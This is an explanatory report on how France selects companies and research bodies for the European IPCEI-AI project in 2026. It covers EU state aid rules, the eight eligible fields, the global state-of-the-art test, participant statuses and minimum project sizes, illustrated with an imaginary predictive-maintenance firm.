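# France's selection of participants for the European AI project IPCEI-AI (2026)

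## What France opened in summer 2026 and what an IPCEI is

On 28 July 2026 the French government opened a call for projects to choose the French companies and research bodies that will take part in the IPCEI-AI, a European industrial project on artificial intelligence. The call closed on 9 September. IPCEI stands for Important Project of Common European Interest (in French PIIEC, *projet important d'intérêt européen commun*). Once the European Commission approves an IPCEI, several EU states use their own money to subsidise linked projects on terms that EU law would otherwise forbid.

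According to Sophianet, a French technology news site, companies with a central project could apply as direct participants, and companies or research bodies with a smaller linked project could apply as associated partners. Each project had to belong to one of eight fields, ranging from foundation models (large general-purpose AI models that others adapt) to telecommunications networks. Applicants also had to work with partners across borders and show what jobs and investment their projects would bring. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, presented IPCEI-AI as a way for Europe to reduce its technological dependence. Eighteen states were involved when the call opened, according to Alliancy's *PIIEC IA, le gouvernement lance un appel à projets pour l'industrie européenne*. By mid-September there were nineteen, with Germany coordinating.

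Three public bodies matter on the French side. The Directorate General for Enterprises (DGE), the economy ministry's industrial policy department, explained the scheme to companies in December 2025 in slides titled *Lancement français du PIIEC-IA* (2025). The General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI) acts for the prime minister in steering France 2030, the state investment plan under which the call runs. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, is one of four institutions that carry out the plan, according to a call document from France 2030 (2025). It already runs another AI call for the state, "Pionniers de l'IA", and the French government's *France 2030* (2026) lists the latest winners. In mid-July, the French government opened a sister call for a semiconductor IPCEI and sent applicants to Bpifrance's website for the specifications and to its online platform to apply.

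### The state aid rule and its exception

Under EU law, state aid is an advantage that a government gives to selected firms. It can take the form of a grant, a cheap loan, a guarantee or a tax break. Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union declares such aid incompatible with the single market if it distorts competition, or threatens to, and affects trade between member states.

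The rule exists largely to keep states from trying to outspend each other on subsidies. If France paid a French cloud provider to build a new platform, a competitor in Poland or the Netherlands would lose customers to a rival whose costs French taxpayers had covered, and its own government would come under pressure to subsidize it too. The states with the most money would win most of these contests.

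Many ordinary subsidies are allowed under exemptions that the Commission has written in advance, which limit how much a state may give and what share of the costs it may cover. If no exemption covers the aid, the state has to notify the Commission, and Article 108(3) of the treaty bars it from paying until the Commission has decided. If the state pays anyway, the Commission can order it to recover the money from the firm with interest, and a company under such a recovery order cannot join an IPCEI.

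The IPCEI has its own legal basis in Article 107(3)(b), which MPUDT, the Croatian ministry responsible for digital affairs, cites for the AI project. This treaty provision allows the Commission to accept aid "to promote the execution of an important project of common European interest". It does not require the Commission to do so, so no state is entitled to the exception, however many partners it has. The Commission explains how it uses this discretion in the IPCEI Communication, and it will judge the AI projects against that text.

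IPCEIs appeal to companies mostly because public money can support a project beyond research and development. It can cover research and development, including pilot lines, and then first industrial deployment. This is the scaling-up of a new technology after the pilot stage and before mass production, when the company is still testing with users and not yet running production as an ordinary business. This stage is expensive, and private investors are often reluctant to fund it. Infrastructure in energy, transport, the environment, digital technology and health can also qualify, and support for it may continue until the installation is fully operational.

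### The conditions that define an IPCEI

The DGE describes two forms of IPCEI. One is a single investment that several states undertake together, such as the bridge to Malmö that Sweden and Denmark paid for. The other is an "integrated project", which groups many separate company projects in one common programme. The IPCEI-AI is an integrated project, like the earlier IPCEIs on batteries, hydrogen and nanoelectronics.

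At least four member states have to take part. The project as a whole must also make a clear, concrete and identifiable contribution to an EU objective, so a general appeal to European competitiveness would not be enough. The European Commission's Representation in Spain, in *La Comisión acoge con satisfacción el diseño del primer proyecto importante* (2026), ties the AI project to the Commission's AI Continent action plan, its strategy for applying AI and a proposed law on cloud and AI development.

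The integration requirement is harder to meet than the required number of states. The individual projects must pursue the same aim within a common structure or roadmap and complement one another, and each must contribute significantly to the European objective. If nineteen governments each chose companies separately and then combined the applications, the result would not be an integrated project. A French company with an excellent project that no other participant needs is therefore in a weak position, which is one reason the call put so much weight on cross-border partners.

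Then comes market failure. The applicant has to show that the market, left alone, would not deliver the project, and that public money would change this. FrenchWeb's *PIIEC IA*, a guide for applicants published in August 2026, draws on a DGE document from 2024 to set out four situations that can count:

- The project creates value that its developer cannot charge for. An open framework for testing AI models, for example, may help a whole industry and earn its maker very little.
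- Several parties have to invest at once. An industrial AI model needs data, computing power, pilot sites and customers who are willing to change how they work, and none of them wants to move first.
- Investors know less than the company does about whether the technology will work, and so hold back. A difficult fundraising round does not prove this by itself.
- The technology has environmental benefits that its price does not reflect, as when a new method sharply cuts the energy that a model uses.

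The second is probably the most natural argument for an IPCEI in particular. A national grant can deal with the other three reasonably well, but one government, paying only its own firms, has trouble solving a coordination problem that spans several countries.

The benefits must also reach beyond the companies that receive the aid and matter to the wider European economy or society. EU practice calls these benefits spillovers. An industrial firm may apply, for instance, but according to FrenchWeb it must produce a technology or an infrastructure that other European companies could benefit from, not just modernise its own factories. This condition conflicts somewhat with the firm's own interest, since the more it shares, the less it can keep for itself, and that conflict is part of the case for aid.

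According to the DGE's slides, public funding cannot cover 100% of a project's costs, so companies must put in some of their own money. FrenchWeb, which also relies on the DGE, reports that aid can in theory reach 100% of eligible costs if the project needs that much to break even. Both can be true because eligible costs exclude some of what a company spends. For example, an IPCEI does not normally pay for mass production of a new product. Instead of a fixed percentage of the budget, the limit on aid is the funding gap, the amount by which a project's discounted costs exceed its discounted revenues.

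The project must also be consistent with phasing out environmentally harmful subsidies, and the aid's benefits must outweigh the harm to competition and to trade between member states. This second test addresses the same concern as the original ban. A project that meets the definition of an IPCEI still has to undergo a competition analysis, and each direct participant has to supply figures on its own market share and on its competitors.

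### National money, and no grant yet

Each state in an IPCEI pays its own participants out of its own budget, and the EU's role is to permit the payment. European funds may top up a project, within the rules on combining different kinds of aid, but they are not the main source.

The earlier IPCEI on cloud computing offers a comparison of scale. When the Commission approved it on 5 December 2023, seven states, including France, were to provide up to €1.2 billion, and the Commission expected this to attract another €1.4 billion in private investment (IEU Monitoring, 2023). Nineteen companies took part, so public funding averaged a little over €60 million per company and made up somewhat less than half of the total. *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) puts the AI project at more than €10 billion across the nineteen states. If that figure includes both public and private money, the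 AI project is nearly four times the size of the cloud project. The figure does not show France's share.

It is unclear how much France will spend. Neither Sophianet nor Alliancy gave a French budget when they reported the launch. In June 2026 the prime minister had promised €655 million for AI in general, but Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly find that sum in the 2027 budget bill, which the government presented on 1 October and which has no article on AI. The money may still exist, because payments under France 2030 do not need a separate article on AI. But companies that applied in September had no published French budget to help them judge their chances.

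When France selects a company, it adds the company's file to those it submits to the European Commission, but selection does not itself bring a payment. The participating states first show the Commission draft files, a stage called pre-notification. The Commission then examines whether the projects meet its criteria, and it examines direct participants individually. France may not pay their aid until the Commission approves it, and the Commission may ask for changes to a project or to the sum before it agrees. A selected company can therefore still receive less than it asked for, or nothing.

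Eleven of the nineteen states plan to aid direct participants and announced that they would begin pre-notification in September 2026, according to the Commission's Representation in Spain. France is presumably one of the eleven, since it was recruiting direct participants. Its call closed on 9 September, so it had at most three weeks to choose companies and start sending drafts if it was to meet the common schedule. Italy had finished collecting applications early in the year, according to Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*, and Luxembourg had opened its round in May with its government's *Call for expression of interest* (2026).

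France had already held a call for expressions of interest over the winter, which surveyed possible projects and awarded no money. The state used it to see what French companies might invest, to inform its negotiations with the other governments, and to pick companies for matchmaking, the European event where they look for partners abroad. Companies that took part in the winter call could enter the summer one with potential partners already identified.

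### Timeline, November 2024 to December 2026

The project began almost two years before the French call. *IPCEI AI Value Chain* (2026), a project description from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, traces it to talks among member states on which digital technologies might suit an IPCEI.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Thirteen member states endorse two digital IPCEI proposals, one of them on AI | RVO |
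| April 2025 | The Commission sets up a support hub to help states design IPCEIs and prepare their files | Commission's Representation in Spain |
| 10 December 2025 | The DGE presents the French call for expressions of interest | DGE |
| 30 January 2026 | That call closes at noon, Paris time | DGE |
| March 2026 | Scheduled date of the European matchmaking event | DGE |
| 28 July 2026 | France opens its call for projects | Alliancy |
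| 9 September 2026 | The call closes | Sophianet |
| 16 September 2026 | The Commission welcomes the design of the project by nineteen states; eleven of them are to begin pre-notification that month | Commission's Representation in Spain |
| 1 October 2026 | The French government presents its budget bill for 2027 | Boero |
| December 2026 | No Commission approval is public yet; the first projects could start in the first quarter of 2027 under the September schedule | Key4biz, for the schedule |

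## Which AI projects qualify

A project qualifies for the IPCEI-AI if it belongs to one of France's eight fields, aims to go beyond the best technology available worldwide, and needs aid only for the stages before ordinary commercial production. Most serious AI work would fit at least one of the fields, and the other two conditions exclude far more projects.

An imaginary French firm wants to predict when factory machines will break down. It collects vibration, temperature and electrical readings from presses, pumps and machine tools in several companies' plants, and trains a single model on all of them. If the model works, a manufacturer could connect a machine that was not in the training data and get useful warnings within weeks, without first recording a year of breakdowns. The project meets the minimum size, and the firm has found partners in Germany and Italy. Only part of the firm's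 plan would qualify for aid.

### The eight fields

The DGE's eight fields closely follow a list of objectives in the *Value Chain Description* (2025), a design document the participating states drew up in the summer of 2025 for their national selection rounds. A project can belong to several fields, and applicants could tick as many as applied on the form for the winter call, the Service de l'économie numérique's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*.

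The first field is open and competitive foundation models. FrenchWeb gives the example of a specialised model for industry, health or energy, so the sensor firm could apply here. The participating states describe such sector models as working on business and machine data instead of language, including tables, time series and signals. They also suggest building physics into the models. For the sensor firm, that might mean training its model to make predictions consistent with how heat and vibration travel through a worn bearing.

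Two fields concern the computing behind the models. In cloud services for AI, a company might write software that lets one training run use servers from several European providers, dividing the work so that slow links between data centres do not delay the whole run. In energy efficiency, another company might find a way to run a large model on half as many processors without losing accuracy. The states have an economic reason to include energy efficiency, as they estimate that industrial electricity costs 1.5 to 3 times as much in Europe as in competing economies.

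The fourth field is secure access to data. The sensor firm would need this early, because manufacturers do not like to hand over readings that reveal how much they produce and how often their machines fail. The firm could use federated learning, in which each manufacturer trains a copy of the model in its own plant and sends back only the resulting changes to the model, so the readings never leave the plant. The firm then merges these changes into a shared version. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so a project might add secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs.

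AI as a service means customers rent models, data or computing power over the internet. A project might let a small engineering office adapt an industrial model to its own drawings without owning a server. The sixth field, open-source frameworks, covers common tools that anyone can use and modify. One candidate is a framework for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own and pass work to one another. Protocols such as MCP and A2A already connect agents to tools and to each other, and the states want developers to build on these protocols. A project could add an open test suite that shows how a group of agents behaves when one fails.

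The seventh field is the use of AI in particular sectors. One existing French example is ORCHESTRO, a project in which Gobano Robotics and Nio Robotics coordinate different AI models to automate production in small and mid-sized manufacturers. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *La France soutient financièrement les "Pionniers de l'IA"* (2026), it is one of the first 23 winners of "Pionniers de l'IA", a national scheme that is separate from IPCEI-AI and much smaller. The last field is telecommunications networks. An operator might develop a model that forecasts traffic on its 5G network and shifts capacity between antennas before congestion starts. France made telecoms a separate field, although the European list of objectives mentions them only as an example of a sector that could adopt AI.

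The states also divide the European project into six components, from raw data to finished services. MPUDT presents these six as the project's themes in Croatia, so a French applicant looking for partners abroad may have to match the two lists. The lists correspond roughly as follows.

| French field | Closest European components |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | General language and reasoning models; sector-specific models |
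| Cloud for AI | Deployment and operations, though cloud services support all six components |
| Energy efficiency | None of its own; it applies to the whole chain, with some specific tasks under deployment and operations |
| Secure data access | Data processing, orchestration and provisioning |
| AI as a service | AI services and use cases; deployment and operations |
| Open-source frameworks | Open platform for AI |
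| Sector applications | AI services and use cases; sector-specific models |
| Telecom networks | AI services and use cases |

The European list separates two kinds of foundation model that France groups together, large language models and sector-specific models. The states write that large language models are becoming a commodity, but they consider the added value of sector-specific models very high. MPUDT likewise argues that European industry needs highly specialised models and already holds large amounts of data to train them on. The sensor firm therefore closely matches what the states want. A company building a general-purpose chatbot model is also eligible, but it will find the innovation test much harder to pass.

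### Progress beyond the global state of the art

The European Commission's *Criteria for the analysis of the compatibility with the internal market* (2021), known as the IPCEI Communication, sets out the legal test. Research projects must be highly innovative or add important value in research and innovation, given the state of the art in their sector. For the AI project, the participating states specified that this means progress beyond the *global* state of the art, and the DGE told French companies the same in December 2025. A product that would be new in Europe does not qualify if a company outside Europe already sells an equivalent.

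Applicants have to state measurable outcomes and explain why these are difficult to achieve, according to the European Commission's *Participating in an Important Project of common European Interest*. Members of the Joint European Forum, the body in which member states and the Commission work on IPCEIs, wrote this guide for companies. A promise of better maintenance would not be enough for the sensor firm. It could state that the best products on sale need six months of readings from a new machine before their warnings become reliable, and that its own model will need two weeks. It would then have to explain why nobody has managed this, perhaps because identical machines vibrate differently after years of wear and breakdowns are so rare that the data contain few examples to learn from.

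The test is difficult for a French developer of general-purpose models to pass. In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. The best models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are Chinese. A French model that only equalled these would not advance the global state of the art. Even equalling them would be hard, because Europe has 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has 70%, according to the states' own figures from 2025.

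The models used for comparison also keep improving. The states' 2025 description listed GPT-4 and BERT among its examples of large language models, though both were already well behind the leading models. A developer's promise in September 2026 to beat the best model at the time may be out of date before the Commission decides.

There are two ways around this. The first is in a footnote to the Communication, where the European Commission accepts that a project may start behind the state of the art and work towards it, provided the company credibly explains how it will then go further. A French developer could therefore spend the first years of a project catching up. I expect this would be difficult to argue for general ability, since the developer would have to predict both its own progress and that of much richer competitors.

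The second way is to lead on something other than general ability. The test refers to the sector concerned, so a developer could claim progress in reducing its model's energy use, documenting its training data, or handling engineering data. The more narrowly the Commission defines the sector, the easier it is to lead, but a model that leads the world only in a small specialty has a weaker claim to be important for Europe as a whole.

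European ownership alone does not qualify a project. The states want "sovereign" models, which Europeans could develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers. The Commission looks favourably on projects that reduce a significant strategic dependency, but they must also meet the compulsory criteria. A European copy of a leading American model could therefore make Europe less dependent and still not qualify.

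### Why buying or integrating existing tools is not enough

According to FrenchWeb, a company that wants to buy an AI tool, integrate an existing model or automate a few internal processes should look to adoption schemes such as "Osez l'IA" rather than IPCEI-AI. The Direction générale des Entreprises also helps these companies by inviting AI suppliers, in its *Lancement d'un Appel à Manifestation d'Intérêt*, to join a public list for small and mid-sized businesses. The listed suppliers receive no direct funding.

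The exclusion follows from the innovation test. A tool that anyone can buy is already part of the state of the art, and a company that installs it improves only its own operations. If the sensor firm paid for access to an American model, used it to analyse machine readings and showed the results on a dashboard, the project would fail the test even if customers liked the product.

As an exception, applicants may use components already on the market if combining them removes a technical obstacle that nobody has overcome before. Suppose the sensor firm combines an existing open model, standard industrial computers and a known encryption method to train the model across competing manufacturers' plants without any manufacturer seeing another's data. If earlier attempts failed because the encryption slowed training too much, and the firm has a convincing way to fix that, the combination could count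 as innovation.

It is less clear whether adapting someone else's model qualifies. The states' objectives for the project include new methods of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. A firm that invents a better method can argue that it qualifies, but one that applies a standard method to its own data probably cannot, even if the resulting model is useful and took a lot of work.

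The DGE describes the field of sector applications as the systematic integration of AI into concrete uses, and Alliancy sees the project as an effort to speed up adoption more than to create a new OpenAI. The states' description partly reconciles this focus on adoption with the points above. They want applications to serve as reference implementations that other companies can follow, and they want common evaluation methods so that customers can compare suppliers.

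### Where first industrial deployment begins and ends

Aid for first industrial deployment can support the work of making an AI model reliable enough for factories to use. Research alone rarely achieves this. A model that performs well in one plant may fail in the next, and finding out why takes time and money. The European Commission sets limits on this aid in the Communication.

The deployment must follow from research that the applicant describes in the same project. Another organisation may have done that research, provided the company deploying the technology acquires the rights to the results. The sensor firm could build on a method from a university laboratory if it obtained a licence.

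The deployment must also include important research of its own, without which the project could not succeed. The Commission does not define this research. The competition lawyer Ysewyn (2022), in *The Commission has revised its communication on the criteria*, interprets it, based on the Commission's other decisions, as fundamental research, industrial development, experimental development or a mix of them. For the AI project, the participating states also require that the challenges of deployment call for innovation well beyond the global state of the art. A company must therefore be innovative in both its research and its deployment. If only the research is innovative, the aid should end when the research is finished.

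Subsidised work must end before mass production and commercial activity. In a battery factory, engineers can tell a trial batch from a production line running at full speed. Software has no such clear boundary, because once the sensor firm has a working model, it can make more copies for almost nothing. The company therefore has to set performance targets in advance to mark the boundary. The firm might define the end of deployment as the point at which its model catches nine failures in ten, with at most one false alarm per machine per month, in plants that supplied none of the training data. When the model reaches that level, the firm is ready to sell it and the subsidised stage is over.

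FrenchWeb advises applicants to divide their programme into research, prototypes and demonstrators, first industrial deployment, and large-scale production or sales. The sensor firm's plans would divide like this:

| Activity | Stage | Eligible for aid? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a way to train on readings from several plants without moving the data | Research | Yes |
| Testing model designs that combine sensor signals with the physics of the machines | Research | Yes |
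| Running a first version on one production line to see whether its warnings are right | Prototype | Yes, as part of research and development |
| Installing the model in a dozen very different plants, where researchers redesign it as unexpected failures appear | First deployment | Yes, if this work is innovative in itself |
| Selling a few trial licences to get feedback or certification | First deployment | Yes, if testing requires the sales |
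| Selling subscriptions to hundreds of factories | Commercial production | No |
| Adding new screens and reports for existing customers | Product update | No |

The trial licences are eligible because the Commission does not count limited sales during testing as commercial activity. The activity in the last row is ineligible because newer versions of existing products do not count as first deployment, even if they come early in the project.

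The Communication defines first industrial deployment as the steps that come after the pilot line, and the DGE treats pilot lines as part of research and development. FrenchWeb, however, includes pilot lines in first industrial deployment. An applicant would be safer following the Commission, which has the final say.

Another difficulty is that AI companies often keep retraining a model after customers have started to use it. The sensor firm could argue for years that its product was still being trained and so still in research, which would extend the subsidised stage well into ordinary business. Targets set in advance limit this only if they are demanding and precise.

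### Safety, explainability and openness

In the *Value Chain Description*, the participating states call research on data provenance, model alignment, safety, introspection and explainability a prerequisite for general foundation models. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and society intend, and explainability means people can understand why it produced a given answer. The states also want ways to evaluate models for fairness, robustness and consistency with European values and rules.

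They also set tasks for other parts of the chain. Developers of deployment tools should monitor models continuously for bias and for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Those who build platforms for AI agents should work on making agents predictable and on how they fail, particularly where failure would be serious. Sector-specific models need industrial-grade safety and security. Some of this makes commercial sense for the sensor firm, since a plant manager will hesitate to stop a production line because of a warning that nobody can explain.

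The states are more cautious about openness. They favour open-source models because these reduce dependence on a few suppliers and let researchers reproduce results, but they ask for open access to weights and training data only "where appropriate". Companies with confidential data, as the sensor firm would have, could therefore still qualify.

France does not appear to have turned the safety passages into a selection criterion. In December 2025 the DGE said it expected projects to fit one of the fields, set out their research and any first deployment, offer a major innovation, strengthen European industry against outside competition, and build European technology chains with lasting economic benefits. The form for the winter call has sections on the state of the art and on scientific obstacles but none on safety or alignment. The closest item is a request to suggest relevant research fields,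 with ethics and law among the examples. Sophianet and Alliancy did not mention safety when they reported the criteria for the summer call, but neither published the full specifications.

France included openness in its definitions of two of the eight fields, foundation models and open-source frameworks, but did not make it a general condition for the other six.

A foundation-model developer can therefore include alignment research in its project and seek aid for it, but the published criteria don't penalize applicants who leave it out. The states' description uses the word "prerequisite", which gives French officials a good reason to ask about alignment research. They don't have to ask, because the description is guidance and marked as subject to change. The EU's AI Act and data protection law apply in any case, but complying with them is not the same as doing new safety research.

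### The separate project for computing infrastructure

The states planned the IPCEI-AI together with a sister project, the IPCEI on Compute Infrastructure Continuum (IPCEI-CIC). The IPCEI-AI concentrates on research, and the IPCEI-CIC on building infrastructure. The *Project Description* (2025) for the IPCEI-CIC describes a network of computing sites across Europe. The largest are data centres of up to 50 megawatts. The smallest are installations of up to 200 kilowatts, located within 5 kilometres of the user to handle tasks that need a response within a millisecond.

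The sensor firm may need computers close to its customers' plants, so that a machine can stop before a fault destroys it. Writing software that runs the model on such computers belongs in the IPCEI-AI, while building a small data centre beside an industrial estate and renting out its capacity belongs in the IPCEI-CIC. The states also want the IPCEI-CIC to include regional "satellites" of Europe's large AI computing centres, where companies such as the sensor firm could train and adapt small and mid-sized models.

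The two projects also come under different rules. Digital infrastructure is exempt from the innovation test for research projects if it is of great importance to EU strategies or contributes significantly to the internal market. In return, every participant in the IPCEI-CIC must open its infrastructure to all users on non-discriminatory terms, including price. The infrastructure rules will better suit a company that mainly wants help paying for servers, provided it is willing to share them with competitors.

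France's cloud field is close to this boundary. The DGE defines it as the *design* of cloud services for developing, training and running models, which suggests that it covers new software and methods more than data centres.

A third project with a confusingly similar name, the IPCEI-CIS, is the cloud project that the Commission approved in 2023. It funds research into cloud and edge computing, which processes data near its source. The European Commission's *Commission approves up to €1.2 billion support by 7 Member States* (2023) lists data processing tools and advanced applications among the project's four areas, so it already overlaps with AI. FBK's *Ipcei* describes an example, a project that began in May 2025 and develops AI that runs at the edge with less energy and computing power. A French applicant in energy efficiency or telecoms would have to show how its work goes beyond projects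 like this one. The three projects are also linked in practice, because the states want the IPCEI-CIC's hardware to run applications that follow the IPCEI-CIS's technical design.

The largest computing centres are funded separately. On 30 July 2026, two days after France opened its call, the EU launched a tender for seven AI "gigafactories", each with the equivalent of at least 75,000 high-performance processors. According to Boursorama's *IA : à la traîne face à la Chine et aux Etats-Unis* (2026), the tender should bring together about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. A French developer that needs computing power on that scale would have to rent it from a gigafactory or elsewhere, and use the IPCEI-AI for the research.

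## Who can take part and how large a project must be

Companies and research bodies can apply to the French call as direct participants or associated partners, depending largely on the size of their project. FrenchWeb reports a minimum spending base of €100 million for a direct participant. As an associated partner, a company needs at least €10 million and a public research body €4 million. The spending base (*assiette*) is the part of a project's costs that the state counts when it checks the minimum size and calculates the aid.

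These figures come from FrenchWeb alone. Alliancy and Sophianet gave no thresholds when they reported the call, and the DGE gave none when it presented the scheme in December 2025. The binding text is the call specification, which a company close to one of the limits would need to check. The figures are plausible. In the 2023 cloud IPCEI, public aid and expected private investment together came to about €137 million per company, which is consistent with a floor of €100 million for a central project.

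A project's spending base is usually smaller than its budget because it excludes mass production and includes only the depreciation of equipment, in proportion to the project's use of it. For example, if a company buys AI processors for €30 million, writes them off over five years and uses them for a four-year project half the time, they add €12 million to the base.

The DGE hopes to bring together developers of general or specialised AI components, cloud and hosting providers, smaller industrial firms that supply technology to one sector, and manufacturers with databases and production problems to work on. It also wants suppliers of "mature" AI solutions. This seems to conflict with the innovation test, so such a supplier would presumably have to develop something new for the project.

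### Direct participants

A direct participant asks for a large amount of aid, helps coordinate the work across borders, and makes stronger commitments than other participants on investment, sharing results and follow-up. FrenchWeb says the status is for companies registered in France. As reported, the condition does not restrict ownership, so the French subsidiary of a foreign group could in principle apply, although some foreign parent companies may be unwelcome in a project that aims at European sovereignty.

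The aid falls under state aid rules specific to IPCEIs. The Commission examines it individually, but the aid can cover up to the full funding gap and pay for first industrial deployment as well as research.

The scrutiny means a lot of work for the company, which has to describe its project and market position, model costs and revenues over the product's whole life, and answer an environmental questionnaire. A company that has never forecast sales ten years ahead for a product that does not exist yet will need help, and it will have to defend the forecast when officials question it.

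### Associated partners

An associated partner makes a smaller contribution, such as a component, a research platform, a use case or part of a first deployment. Its aid normally goes through the General Block Exemption Regulation (GBER), which contains exemptions from the state aid ban. Finland and Luxembourg use this route for their associated partners in the AI project. France very likely does too, since Clubic's *Sur les semi-conducteurs, la France repart à la chasse aux financements européens* (2026) reports a lighter procedure for associated partners in the French semiconductor call.

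The GBER route is quicker, but it caps the aid at a fixed share of costs. The Luxembourg government's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Important Project* (2026) gives the maximum rates there:

| Type of work | Large company | Medium company | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Experimental development | 45% | 55% | 65% |

Industrial research is the search for new knowledge for a future product, while experimental development uses existing knowledge to create a new or better product through prototypes, pilots and tests. The rates include a top-up of 25%, apparently percentage points, for projects in which companies collaborate or work across borders and spread their results. If so, the rate for a large company developing a prototype alone would drop to 20%. French rates may differ but must comply with the same regulation.

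Luxembourg funds only these two types of work, which excludes first industrial deployment as such. This would matter enormously to a chip maker, because scaling up means buying a production line. It matters less to an AI company, because experimental development can include testing a product in real operating conditions, as long as the main purpose is to improve it technically. The imaginary firm that predicts machine breakdowns could probably claim much of its work in a dozen plants under this heading while its researchers were still redesigning the model there, but not once they were only making routine adjustments.

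The clearest account of what an associated partner owes in return is Austrian, in the Federal Ministry of Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure's *IPCEI (Important Projects of Common European Interest)* (2026). It describes these duties as largely comparable to those of direct participants, with less administration:

- **Cross-border work.** The partner sets up at least three cooperations with other participants abroad, at least one of them with a direct participant. A letter of intent has to back up that one by the time of formal notification.
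- **Sharing results.** It carries out at least one spillover activity with effects in three or more member states. The activity must go beyond what the project needs for its own purposes, so publishing a test method that other firms can use might count, but delivering the promised software would not.
- **Reporting.** It sends the ministry a short annual report on progress, cooperation and spillovers, and contributes to a yearly report at European level. It also agrees to the publication of its name and the non-confidential parts of its project.
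- **Running the programme.** It attends workshops and governance meetings, and may have to help pay for the programme's management in money or in kind. The participating states have yet to settle the amount.

The ministry can withdraw the status from a partner that persistently neglects these duties, and a partner can leave at any time by writing to the ministry.

Luxembourg also requires three independent partners, including a direct participant, which suggests that the rule applies across the whole project, including to French associated partners. The partners must actually work together. Austria uses the GBER's definition, which requires partners to share the risks and results, so buying a service from a German company would not count. Under this rule, the firm that predicts breakdowns would need a third partner besides its German and Italian ones, and it would have to check that one of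 the three is a direct participant.

### Indirect partners

An indirect partner takes part without either of the main statuses. According to Business Finland's *IPCEI AI (Artificial Intelligence) funding call* (2026), it may be linked to the project through a supply chain, a pilot, research cooperation or work to spread knowledge. Examples could include a hospital that tests a participant's model on its own scans, or a trade association that teaches its members to use the results.

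France admitted indirect partners to its winter survey but not to its summer call. On the survey form from the Service de l'économie numérique, applicants had to tick one of the three statuses. France may admit indirect partners later. For the semiconductor project, the French government's *France 2030 : lancement d'un appel à projets pour sélectionner les acteurs français* (2026) promised a separate scheme to select them at a later date. Until a similar scheme exists for AI, an organisation that ticked "indirect partner" in January has to find a participant willing to work with it and cannot count on IPCEI aid of its own.

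### Choosing between the two statuses

The €100 million minimum determines how most applicants can take part. A company that could meet it can instead propose a smaller project and apply as an associated partner.

The case for direct status is strongest when the expensive part of the project comes after the research, or when the fixed GBER rates would leave the company too much to pay. It is weak when the product will be out of date before the Commission decides. A national agency can in principle grant aid to an associated partner sooner, because that aid does not need the Commission's individual approval. A new generation of AI models can appear within six months, so some companies may do better with a smaller grant that arrives earlier.

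The paperwork will probably be more of a burden than applicants tend to assume. Large groups have lawyers and economists who have dealt with state aid before, but in a company of forty people, the person who understands the technology well enough to write the application is probably also the one building it.

FrenchWeb warns associated partners to check carefully who will own the intellectual property, who may exploit it and who can access the data. It sees little point in joining a large consortium unless the company also benefits from the resulting technologies and markets. For example, the direct participant working with the firm that predicts breakdowns might be a German group building a data platform for factories. The group may ask for the right to offer the improved model to all its platform's customers. If the firm grants that right for free, the group could become its strongest competitor.

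The firm's model will have been trained on readings that belong to several manufacturers. If one of them leaves, it can take its readings back, but retraining the model without them may cost millions, a problem that older industrial projects rarely had. The contract therefore has to cover the trained model as well as the data. It has to settle whether the firm may go on selling the model, whether a departing manufacturer may keep a copy, and whether anyone may use it to train another model.

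The associated partner is in the weaker position in all these negotiations because it needs a letter of intent from a direct participant, who can choose among many candidates from many countries. Austria's timetable adds pressure, since its applicants must have started all three cooperations by the final pre-notification date, planned for 30 September 2026. French applicants may have had to meet the same date. A letter of intent usually leaves the detailed terms open, so a company can sign one in time and negotiate ownership afterwards, but it would be wise to write down what it already owns before signing.

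The associated partner may lose the cooperation its status depends on if the Commission rejects the direct participant's project or the group loses interest. Links with two direct participants would be a sensible precaution.

### What the thresholds mean for three companies

A start-up with forty engineers, each costing €100,000 a year including overheads, would spend €16 million over four years, which is above the minimum for an associated partner. At Luxembourg's rate for experimental development in a small company, the aid could reach €10.4 million, leaving the start-up to find the other €5.6 million. It would be too small for direct status, since a spending base of €100 million over five years would require 200 such engineers or a very large computing bill. A start-up with fifteen engineers would spend €6 million over four years, which is below the minimum even for an associated partner.

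A start-up's losses can also make it ineligible for aid. Business Finland cannot fund a company "in difficulty", a term of EU law that also applies in France under the GBER. A limited company can count as "in difficulty" when its accumulated losses exceed half of its share capital, including what investors paid above the shares' face value. Small and medium-sized companies less than three years old are exempt from this rule. AI start-ups often lose money for years while they develop a product, so older ones may need to raise new capital before they can receive aid.

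A mid-sized manufacturer with 1,500 employees and €300 million in annual sales could afford a €10 million project over four years, which would take less than 1% of its sales a year. A €100 million project over five years would take nearly 7%, too much for most manufacturers to stake on one AI project. Associated status is the natural choice, but the company may struggle to find €10 million of research to put in the spending base, because installing AI in its own workshops does not count. Its best assets are its machines and the data they produce, so it may be more useful to the project as a place where others test their models.

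This manufacturer would also get less aid than a medium-sized company. EU law defines a medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 employees, so the manufacturer counts as large. At Luxembourg's rates, it could receive at most €4.5 million for €10 million of experimental development.

The threshold is no obstacle for a large group. A telecoms or aerospace group that spends €500 million a year on research would use 4% of that budget for a €100 million project spread over five years. It will find it harder to show that it would not have paid for the project without aid, and to accept that competitors will learn from the results. It can also enter a smaller project as an associated partner, which might suit a group that wants to work with the other participants without giving the Commission a detailed forecast of its business.

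Many specialised AI companies have good technology but fewer than twenty-five engineers, so they cannot reach France's €10 million minimum project size unless they buy a lot of computing. A public laboratory can enter with a €4 million project, so a small company may do best to work with one, though the laboratory would then hold the participant status and receive the aid.

### The semiconductor call

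France set higher minimum project sizes in the call it opened on 16 July 2026 for the IPCEI on advanced semiconductor technologies. According to Clubic, direct participants need a project of at least €150 million and associated partners one of at least €40 million. These minimums are one and a half times the AI figure for direct participants and four times the AI figure for associated partners.

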